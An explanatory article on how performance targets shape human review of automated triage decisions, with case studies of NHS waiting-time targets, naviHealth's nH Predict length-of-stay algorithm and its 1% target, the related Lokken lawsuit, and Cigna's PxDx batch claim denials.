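# How performance targets change human judgement in automated triage

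## Triage tools, performance targets and what a reviewer adds

Triage means sorting cases by urgency or need before anyone deals with them in full. It is most familiar from hospital emergency departments, where a nurse or doctor takes a short history from each new patient, perhaps does a basic examination, and decides who can wait. Courts, welfare agencies and insurers also sort cases, and many now leave part of the sorting to software. A triage tool is software that sorts, scores or summarises cases, or recommends what to do with them, before a person decides them. The reviewer is the person who makes or signs the decision after the tool has run, such as a judge setting bail, an official deciding an asylum claim, or a screener on a child-abuse hotline.

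Reviewers usually also have performance targets, which are numbers an organisation uses to judge, reward or discipline its reviewers, teams or contractors, such as cases closed per day or money saved per quarter. Such targets are much older than AI, and so is the worry that they change the work they measure. A triage tool gives reviewers a quick way to meet their targets, because they can simply accept its output.

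### What the tool does and what it leaves

Some tools rank cases, which sets the order in which people look at them. The reviewer still decides each case from the file, although a case at the bottom of the list may wait a long time. Other tools flag a few cases for attention and pass over the rest. A tool may also recommend the decision itself, such as release or detention, and the reviewer then either accepts the recommendation or overrides it by making a different decision. Other tools summarise a long file so that the reviewer has less to read. The reviewer still makes the whole decision, but the software has already chosen part of what the reviewer will see.

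These jobs tend to lead to different mistakes. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) review the psychological research for lawyers in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. They report that with tools that raise alerts, the typical error is omission, where a person misses a problem because no alert came. With tools that make recommendations, it is commission, where a person follows wrong advice. A summary can presumably cause both, since it can leave a fact out or get one wrong.

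The evidence a reviewer can add is mostly qualitative. It is case information that the tool does not reduce to a variable, such as testimony, clinical notes or a caller's account of what happened next door. In *The Optimization Trap*, an essay on AI in organisations, Jemielniak gives the example of American welfare offices where automated eligibility systems turned away people who plainly qualified. A homeless applicant could fail for lack of the fixed address that the intake form required. A clerk talking to that applicant would know at once why the address field was empty.

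The score may also measure the wrong thing. Jemielniak retells the case of a widely used American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care and used past spending to estimate need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. The algorithm was working as designed, but a reviewer who read the clinical notes might have seen that a patient was sicker than the score suggested.

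A reviewer adds little in a clear case, because the file and the recommendation agree and a few minutes will confirm it. The reviewer matters more in mixed-evidence cases, where the sources conflict, and thin-evidence cases, where there is too little information to support a confident decision, but these cases also take longer to review.

### Four kinds of target

Speed targets set a deadline or a handle time, the minutes a reviewer spends on one case. Volume targets are based on the number of cases a person or team closes. Both reduce the time available for each case. Although neither specifies an outcome, they favour whichever one takes the least work, which is often accepting the triage tool's output.

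A savings target favours refusals by design, because a refusal adds to the money saved or days of care avoided and an approval does not. An agreement target rewards a high agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the tool's recommendation, so it favours the recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Agreement targets can be hard to recognise. For example, the next section covers a target of ending rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted, which is an agreement target expressed in days.

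### Why targets distort work

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known statement of the problem in a 1975 article on British monetary policy: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that this happens because people change their conduct when they know the data they produce will be used to control them. Goodhart's law now circulates mostly in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

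*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is close to Goodhart's and arguably older. Campbell's law holds that the more an organisation relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the process it was supposed to track. The second effect goes beyond Goodhart's law and is the one that matters for triage, because a count of closed cases can stay accurate while the decisions behind it get worse. One of Campbell's examples was a government employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick interviews that did little good. When managers counted job placements, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

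Neither law shows when a target will do serious damage and when it will be harmless. An economic model in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, does. They built it to explain why so many employers pay flat wages even when they could measure output. In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, which in their examples are output and quality in a factory, or basic skills and curiosity in a classroom. For a reviewer, let t₁ be effort spent on closing cases, which the employer can count, and t₂ effort spent on weighing evidence, which the employer cannot. The employer gains B(t₁, t₂), the worker bears a cost C(t₁, t₂), and pay consists of a fixed sum plus α₁ for each unit of counted work.

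The worker puts effort into each task until the reward for doing a little more only just makes up for the extra effort. Suppose both tasks draw on the same pool of effort, so that an extra minute is equally burdensome on either. The worker will then split the day between them only if an extra minute earns the same on each. Weighing evidence earns nothing, because nobody can measure it, so an employer who wants any of it has to set α₁, the pay rate on the other task, to zero as well.

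Where the tasks compete less completely, the best reward for the counted task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's own marginal cost rises with effort. The worker's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the count. The numerator matters most to the argument. The reward for the counted task should be weaker when the uncounted work is more valuable or the two tasks compete more strongly for attention, and it can fall below zero. If C₁₂ is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, and the employer should reward the counted task more strongly.

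The result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's stated assumption that people do some work without an incentive, up to a limit, and that under a flat wage they will divide it as the employer asks. That seems reasonable for professionals who decide other people's cases. The model is also about pay, whereas many reviewers face a warning or a bad appraisal instead of a lost bonus, but a threat attached to one task should draw attention to it in much the same way. In the model, employers also do better to put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. In triage, that would mean a volume target for the staff who clear simple cases and none for the staff who get the conflicting ones.

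### English hospitals, and the case for targets

The English National Health Service (NHS) used performance targets on a very large scale before AI tools were common. From 2001, the Department of Health published yearly star ratings for NHS organisations, based on about 50 kinds of target. Under this regime, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers with poor results risked being sacked.

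Reported performance improved fast. The share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 hardly anyone in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

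Some of the improvement existed only in the records. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to come in under the eight-minute target. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients got through the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey remembered getting through that quickly. In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, a hospital eye clinic met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

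The best evidence on the four-hour limit suggests that it did more good than harm. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied patients near the limit once it was in force nationally. The target did distort decisions. More than 10% of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the deadline, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary from IFS, the research institute where two of the economists worked. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted about 12% more patients, often apparently just to meet the deadline. Yet the target cut waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and deaths among them within 30 days fell by 14%. After a year the reduction was 3%.

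Gruber and colleagues had no untreated group for comparison, so they estimated how waiting times would have been distributed without the spike at four hours. They also assumed that the patients staff hurried through were otherwise like the rest, which they could check only on recorded characteristics. Within those limits the finding looks solid. Deaths fell more in the groups whose waits fell more, and the fall did not vary with how many extra patients the hospital admitted. This suggests that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths. The IFS found the biggest gains in conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where delay can be fatal.

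So the four-hour target both distorted medical decisions and saved lives. That makes sense if prompt care was a large part of what those patients needed. In the eye clinic, the patients who went blind needed appointments that nobody counted. A speed target for reviewers could resemble either case, depending on whether it reduces the time a file sits waiting or the time someone spends reading it.

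Backlogs hurt people. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports on a study of more than five million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. Asylum claimants and defendants held in cells are also waiting for decisions, and a reviewer who spends half a day on one file makes the next person in the queue wait longer.

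Agreement targets in particular can also be defended, because people left to their own judgement are inconsistent. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could depart from it. They were more likely to override it in favour of harsher conditions for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Differences between counties explained part of this gap, but individual judges also treated moderate-risk defendants differently by race. This gives a manager a decent reason to want fewer overrides. But as Jemielniak notes of automated systems generally, a system can apply a bad rule with perfect consistency. Pushing judges to agree with the algorithm more often removes their justified overrides along with the erratic ones.

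The effect of a target depends a good deal on how managers use it. In *Targets*, an editorial in a medical journal, Edwards and Black (2023) describe the New York police's crime-reduction system in the 1990s. Its first leader held local commanders to account for crime figures, but was more likely to fire them for failing to understand the crime in their area than for missing a target. Later leaders demanded counts of police activity instead, and officers gamed them.

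### A day with 32 cases

An example with invented numbers shows how a volume target and a triage tool combine. A reviewer's target is to close 32 cases in 480 minutes. The evidence is clear in 24 of them, which take 10 minutes each. The other 8 have mixed evidence and take 45 minutes each. The total is 240 + 360 = 600 minutes, two hours more than the reviewer has.

Accepting the tool's recommendation without reading the file takes 5 minutes. Doing so in a mixed-evidence case saves 40 minutes, so three such cases close the gap exactly. Suppose the tool errs in 40% of mixed-evidence cases and a careful reviewer errs in 20%. Leaving three files unread then adds 3 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.6 errors a day, or three in a five-day week.

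An extra 0.6 errors over 32 cases raises the overall error rate by a little under 2 percentage points. If 2% of the clear cases are also decided wrongly, overall accuracy falls from 93.5% to 91.6%, and a supervisor who watches only that figure will probably not react. But the error rate among the mixed-evidence cases has risen from 20% to 27.5%, and the risk of a wrong decision has doubled for the three people whose files nobody read. An audit, in which an organisation reviews a random sample of decided cases to estimate how many were wrong, could also miss the increase. A sample of 100 would contain about two more errors than before, which is well within chance variation. Sampling the mixed-evidence cases separately would give a better chance of detecting the increase.

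The reviewer could have saved the same two hours by accepting all 24 clear cases at 5 minutes instead of 10. That would do less harm as long as the ten-minute look prevents an error in fewer than one clear case in 40. But it takes 24 shortcuts instead of three, and someone who is running late in the afternoon will look for the shortcuts that save the most time each. A handle-time target encourages the same choice. Spreading 480 minutes over 32 cases allows an average of 15 minutes, so one mixed-evidence case done properly uses up the allowance for three.

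A reviewer who refuses every shortcut averages just under 19 minutes a case and closes between 25 and 26 cases a day, so the backlog grows by more than 30 a week. If the tool were as accurate as the careful reviewer on the mixed-evidence cases, the extra 40 minutes would not improve the decisions. The benefit of careful review in this example depends on the gap between 40% and 20%, which an organisation can learn only by checking how decisions turned out.

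### Three causes that look alike

The log for that day has the same entry for three difficult cases, showing that the recommendation was accepted in five minutes. In the example, the cause is lack of time, but other causes could produce the same entry, and the remedy depends on the cause.

One possibility is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect a reviewer who has plenty of time and no fear of consequences, but simply trusts the score. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a review of 74 papers that found the effect fairly robust across fields such as aviation and healthcare. They also describe three Dutch experiments, with a total of 2,854 participants, that did not find it. Participants made hypothetical decisions about renewing teachers' contracts, and were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction if they believed it came from an algorithm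 rather than a human expert. In the third experiment, with civil servants, they were less likely to do so. That result may be explained by a recent scandal in the Netherlands over an algorithm that flagged childcare-benefit claimants. Accepting a machine's advice does not by itself show automation bias.

Lack of time can cause over-reliance even when the reviewer doesn't trust the tool. Kazim and Tomlinson treat trust and mental workload as separate influences, and note that people under heavy load can over-rely on a system they have little faith in. The two are hard to separate, since heavy load also makes automation bias more likely and much of the research uses one name for both. Load also rises when a case is complex and the tool's answer is hard to check, as in most cases with mixed evidence. Too little load may also be a problem, because people with hardly anything to do can stop paying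 attention.

A reviewer may also read the whole file, conclude that the tool is wrong, and sign anyway, afraid that an override will lower their agreement rate or lead to an awkward talk with a supervisor. The logged review time would then be more than five minutes, unless the reviewer has learned not to bother reading. Jemielniak describes how a tool's output, once part of the routine, becomes a default that is hard to contest, though some professionals do push back. If the decision later turns out badly, the blame tends to fall on the person who formally had the power to override, even if they had neither the time nor the backing to use it.

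Changing one condition at a time would help to separate the effects of time pressure, the agreement target and automation bias. If the reviewer gets the missing two hours and starts reading the files, time was the main problem. If the five-minute acceptances continue, a manager could take the agreement rate out of appraisals and see whether overrides appear. Acceptance that survives both changes looks more like automation bias, which training or a different display might reduce. Training would do little for a reviewer who already knows that the tool is wrong. Experiments on time pressure, covered in the section on working procedures, vary the available time directly. Routine records rarely show any of these conditions changing alone, because a team that gets a triage tool often gets a new target in the same month.

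## The nH Predict algorithm and the 1% target for rehabilitation stays

Staff at naviHealth, an American company that manages care for people leaving hospital, were using a triage algorithm called nH Predict by 2019, well before the strictest target for matching its forecasts. The known targets date from 2022 and 2023. This makes the effects of the algorithm and the targets easier to separate than usual, although the company also changed owners in between.

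naviHealth works for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they keep more when members use less care. Nursing homes are expensive, and for decades many of them kept patients as long as they could, sometimes billing Medicare for care that nobody needed. Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare, saw a business in this. He bought a small analytics firm for its algorithm, renamed it naviHealth and offered to manage insurers' patients for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital in return for a share of the savings. In 2020 UnitedHealth Group, which also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion.

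Most public knowledge of the algorithm comes from four 2023 stories by Casey Ross and Bob Herman in STAT, a health news outlet. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints them.

### From past patients to a discharge date

A care coordinator, usually a nurse or a therapist, enters the patient's main diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation. The coordinator then uses a series of menus to record details such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether they can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help they need to get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and uses their records to estimate how much therapy the new patient will need, what help they will need afterwards and how many days they will stay. STAT describes a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease,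 diabetes and trouble swallowing, for whom the software estimated a stay of 17 days.

The estimate is an average, so patients who are sicker than the people they resemble on paper will tend to need longer, even if the forecasts are right overall. It is also made near the start of the stay, before anyone knows about later problems, such as an infection or a fall in the second week. Sometimes it conflicts with facts already in the patient's file. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient with a forecast of 13.2 days whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that.

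Past stays are also a poor measure of medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay depends on family support, whether patients can get around their home and what they can afford. An algorithm that learns from those stays will treat a patient who left because the money ran out as one who had recovered. The healthcare algorithm in the previous section, which used past spending to estimate need, had much the same flaw.

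naviHealth has published no study of how accurate its forecasts are, and an outsider would find them hard to check. If an insurer stops paying on the forecast day, many patients will leave at about that time, and their stays will match the forecast whether they were ready or not. The database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so stays cut short in this way could also shorten later forecasts.

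### Who acts on the estimate

UnitedHealth Group's lawyers write in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only a medical director, who is a physician, can deny coverage. On set dates, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the nursing home and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators reviewing patients already in nursing homes, another 460 handling requests for admission, and about 122 medical directors.

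UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says that coordinators use the forecast to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment, and to help set the dates of their reviews. Those dates matter because they determine when someone first asks whether payment should end. STAT reported that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day the algorithm predicted. A patient who needed to stay longer then depended on a coordinator to interrupt the process.

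In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in rehabilitation. Two days before coverage was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in arguing that Walter no longer qualified. Payment stopped on the 17th day, when Walter could not dress or use the toilet without help, according to the medical notes. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This single case doesn't show how common the practice was. But Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, and the denial came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and before the known targets, so those targets cannot fully explain cut-offs on the forecast day.

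Other accounts suggest that the physicians did not always read the evidence coordinators had gathered. In 2021 staff in at least two states complained that the company was cutting off patients they had marked as not ready to leave, including some on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

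A training document from around the time of the takeover told coordinators how to respond when a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to point out that the forecast already accounted for severity and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. It is fair to ask this of a nursing home that earns money by the day, but the question also makes the forecast the default, so the nurse has to justify an exception.

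### A limit on the caseload

In 2022 naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the length nH Predict had forecast. For 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. STAT found the new target in a document listing one coordinator's performance goals and in a presentation that gave a larger group of staff their monthly results.

The target applied to the combined stays of a coordinator's patients. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, their stays could add up to 101 days. naviHealth's spokesperson likewise said the company did not apply the target to any individual patient's care.

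Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days. The forecasts total 340 days, so the 1% target allows 3.4 extra days, or about four hours per patient. If 19 patients leave on the forecast day and one needs 10 more days, the total is 350 days, which is 2.9% over. The coordinator would have just met the 2022 target, which allowed 10.2 extra days, but would miss the 2023 target. To meet it, the other 19 patients would have to leave a combined 6.6 days early.

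A caseload limit is therefore less strict than a limit on each patient's stay, since quick recoveries can offset a slow one. But it also gives the coordinator a reason to look for days to cut from other patients' stays to make up for the slow recovery.

The 2023 goals counted "short stays", in which a patient soon goes back to hospital or chooses to recover at home. Someone with a 17-day forecast who returns to hospital after 7 days would presumably take 10 days off the total, exactly offsetting the slow recovery. A relapse would then improve the coordinator's figures as much as a good early discharge. The 2022 goals did not mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, the change from 3% to 1% tightened the target less than it seems.

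Chance is a bigger problem. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, and individual stays vary around them independently with a standard deviation of 8 days, an invented but moderate figure. The total for one coordinator's 20 patients in a month then has a standard deviation of 8 × √20, or about 36 days, roughly ten times the 3.4 days that the target allows. A coordinator who does everything properly would miss the target about 46% of the time. For 100,000 patients, the allowance is 17,000 days and the standard deviation is only about 2,500, so chance hardly matters. naviHealth's spokesperson said the 1% figure was based on company-wide data. It is a reasonable check at that level, but whether one coordinator meets it in a given month depends largely on chance.

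The evidence that naviHealth punished people for missing the target is weaker than the evidence that the target existed. Three former coordinators, two of them anonymous, told STAT that missing it exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. The third, Amber Lynch, lost the job in 2023 for missing performance goals that included length of stay, but also for missing paperwork deadlines. naviHealth said the target was one of several measures, nobody was judged on it alone, and supervisors responded to a miss by looking more closely at the reasons. Both accounts could be true, since a coordinator with a family to support may feel threatened by that closer look.

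These coordinators distrusted the forecasts, so they do not seem to have suffered from automation bias. They often followed the forecasts anyway because they expected requests for more days to fail or to count against them. They were also short of time. One coordinator had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

A target of this kind can be defended because most patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to pick up an infection, and a coordinator with a date to meet has a reason to order a wheelchair ramp early. One former coordinator supported the use of the algorithm for this reason, and several said it had helped them to understand what patients needed. Some studies, mostly of data from 2018 or earlier, have found that Medicare Advantage members used less care after hospital than people in traditional Medicare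 and did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often. Shorter stays are therefore not in themselves a sign of harm. But the total number of days can be the same whether coordinators removed obstacles to going home or sent people home before they could manage the stairs.

### What Senate staff found at UnitedHealthcare

The best figures on denials concern an earlier decision, whether to admit the patient to a facility. Insurers usually require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve the stay before they will pay for it. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers. In 2019 UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay.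 The rate rose to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same three years, its denial rate for all care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

The report also gives rates for each kind of facility, and multiplying them by the number of requests gives the approximate number of denials.

| Facility | Denial rate, 2019 | Denial rate, 2022 | Denials, 2019 | Denials, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
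| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% | 3,000 | 34,400 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 71.4% | 15,000 | 33,100 |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 83.7% | 4,200 | 7,000 |

Skilled nursing facilities, the nursing homes in which naviHealth manages length of stay, had by far the steepest increase in denials. Also, 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth handled these admissions for UnitedHealthcare. Both facts are consistent with the algorithm being responsible. However, about two-fifths of the additional denials came from the other two kinds of facility, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. Something else must have raised denials there, such as stricter instructions to staff, and it could have done the same in nursing homes.

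Accounts differ on how much nH Predict influenced nursing-home admissions. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital, to determine the best placement. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the document was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions. One current and one former employee told STAT that staff had used the algorithm to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators have not used it for any part of that work since May 2023, which suggests that they did so earlier. The company also says that medical directors never relied on it to deny a request.

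The rise in these rates cannot measure the effect of the 1% target. The rates cover admissions, while the target applied to the length of stays. They also run only to 2022, the year before the 1% target took effect.

The Senate staff also found test results for a different tool, a model that a UnitedHealthcare committee considered in early 2021. It sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those its staff would review. Its weights included the current denial rate for the service and the amount the company could save by automating an approval. According to minutes from April 2021, initial testing had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. The Senate staff note that clinicians still made the denials, but denied more often when they used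 the model.

According to the minutes, the company's explanation was that the model had led to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". This is possible, since people miss things in long files, and a reviewer who finds a good reason to refuse a request should refuse it. But reviewers presumably miss evidence for requests as well as against them. A tool that found both would change some decisions each way, and the denial rate could rise or fall. If the tool was better at finding reasons to refuse, denials would rise even if the original decisions were right. To find out which happened, the company could have asked clinicians who knew neither decision to read the whole file for each changed case.

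The Senate staff acknowledge that their figures cannot show whether algorithms or people were responsible for the denial rates, but they find the rates troubling either way. They also suspect that the worst practices relied on informal pressure on employees, which would leave little trace in software or official records.

### The "90% error rate"

The 90% figure in reports of the lawsuit over nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, though the reports often call it the algorithm's error rate. It usually appears beside an estimate that patients appeal about 0.2% of denials.

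If both figures are accurate, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. The insurer's decision stands in the other 20, and nobody has tested the 99,800 that weren't appealed. The share of wrong denials could be as low as 0.18%, if all the untested ones were right, or as high as 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

Even with a higher appeal rate, most denials would go untested. The Senate staff cite figures from the health-policy organisation KFF showing that patients across Medicare Advantage contested fewer than 10% of denied prior authorisation requests in 2022. The lawyers suing UnitedHealth now put the reversal rate for its prior authorisation denials at over 80%. If patients appealed 10% of 100,000 denials and 80% of those were reversed, at least 8,000 denials would have been wrong, but 90,000 would remain untested.

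The appealed denials are also not a representative sample of all denials. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and someone to help them, which pushes the reversal rate above the true rate of error. But the sickest and most isolated patients may not appeal even when they have a strong case, which would lower the reversal rate.

The outcome of an appeal also does not always show who was right. An insurer may reverse a denial because the hospital has sent a missing document, and the first decision may have been reasonable without it. Nor does a failed appeal prove that the denial was correct. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke a leg in 2020, and nH Predict forecast a stay of 15 days. The insurer stopped paying soon afterwards, while staff still had to move Millam with a hoist. Two levels of appeal upheld the denial, and a count of results at that point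 would have recorded it as correct, but a judge later ordered the insurer to pay for the whole stay.

One patient can also appear in the figures several times. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third a few days later. A former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start another review. naviHealth said there could be good reasons for repeated denials, for example if an obstacle to the patient going home had been removed.

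A company can lower its reversal rate without making better decisions. In late 2022 and early 2023, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed the high number of appeals and reversals. One idea was to collect better clinical information at the outset, which should improve decisions generally. Another was to use machine learning to flag the cases that patients were likely to appeal. If staff take extra care only with the flagged cases, reversals will fall, but mistakes will stay as common in the cases that nobody contests.

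An audit sample avoids most of these problems, because it draws on denials whether or not anyone appealed. The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services published such an audit in 2022, using requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. According to the Senate staff's summary, 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The Inspector General estimated that insurers had wrongly denied 84,812 requests over the year.

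The 13% figure covers many insurers and many kinds of care, so it is not specific to naviHealth. It also excludes stays that an insurer cut short. The Inspector General found that post-acute care was among the areas most prone to wrongful denials, so the rate there may well be higher. Still, 13% is a much better guide than 90% to how often insurers wrongly refused care.

Neither number is an error rate for nH Predict. The algorithm forecasts the length of a stay in days, so its error would be the difference between that forecast and the number of days the patient needed. Nobody outside the company has measured that difference.

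### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, the day STAT published its story about the 1% target. The case is named after Gene Lokken, whose estate is one of the plaintiffs. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) argues that the company let the algorithm dictate coverage and disciplined employees who departed from it. The plaintiffs' lawyers also say that when the insurer did pay for care, it stopped paying after about 8 to 19 days. This would be consistent with ending coverage on a date the algorithm forecast, but checking that requires each patient's forecast as well as the length of the stay.

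In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in a contract. UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on members' care, and the court can consider whether the company kept that promise without ruling on whether Medicare should have paid.

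This is a narrower question than whether the target distorted decisions. In principle, the plaintiffs could win over denials that were medically correct, if the algorithm made them. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) also argues that they overpaid, because their premiums bought a kind of review they did not receive. UnitedHealth could win if physicians really made the decisions, even poor ones. The hardest case to classify is a denial that a physician signed but a coordinator sent up on the forecast day because of the target.

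The two sides fought over the coordinators' records for this reason. UnitedHealth Group agreed to hand over the criteria it used to evaluate medical directors, and documents showing that their pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It refused to do the same for coordinators, arguing that their targets were irrelevant because they could not deny care. That argument is weak if coordinators decide which cases reach a physician, when, and with what evidence.

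Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins largely sided with the plaintiffs on this point in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined post-acute care coordinators and the medical directors who make recommendations on that care. The company must also produce documents on the purpose and design of nH Predict, including whether it meant the algorithm to replace physicians' judgement, and on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. It must name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for the algorithm's source code and underlying data, and for records from the kinds of facility where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict.

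The incentive records could be combined with patients' forecast and actual dates to test directly whether the target changed decisions. If it did, coordinators who were over their limit should have referred more patients to medical directors near the forecast date than coordinators with days to spare, and the difference should have grown when the limit fell from 3% to 1%. If referrals depended only on the patients' condition, neither pattern should appear.

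The case was still a proposed class action in September 2026. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) had given the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. On 1 September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint, over the plaintiffs' objection to a late new defence, and moved the deadline for their expert evidence to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). UnitedHealth still denies that nH Predict decides coverage.

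## Speed and savings targets in insurance claim review

naviHealth's 1% target applied to coordinators, who could send a case to a physician but could not refuse it. Cigna, another large American insurer, measured the speed of the doctors who signed its refusals. The reports about Cigna describe two kinds of work: small claims that software had already checked against a list, and larger requests that nurses had already read.

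### Signing refusals in batches

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum investigated the first kind, using internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it covers each one. A program called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compares incoming claims with the list. If the procedure and the diagnosis do not match, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

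In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

The scorecard probably made little difference to these decisions. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records, so working more slowly would not have given them more evidence. Savings explain the design better. Refusing a claim used to cost up to a few hundred dollars because a nurse and then a doctor had to review it, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid,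 and to save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so refusing them was worthwhile only if nobody reviewed the patient's file.

Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden was one of those who appealed. His doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay even though the test confirmed it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

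Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving correctly coded claims, but that does not explain the company's spreadsheet of PxDx cases, which former Cigna doctors said counted refusals. Cigna also said that PxDx denies nobody care because the patient has already had the treatment. That is true, though the patient may still get the bill. Alan Muney, who led the design of PxDx, said that its list identifies claims Cigna has a right to refuse, and that checking each one by hand would add to the cost of medicine. That is a fair argument for a rule with hardly any exceptions, but the doctor's signature then adds nothing to the decision.

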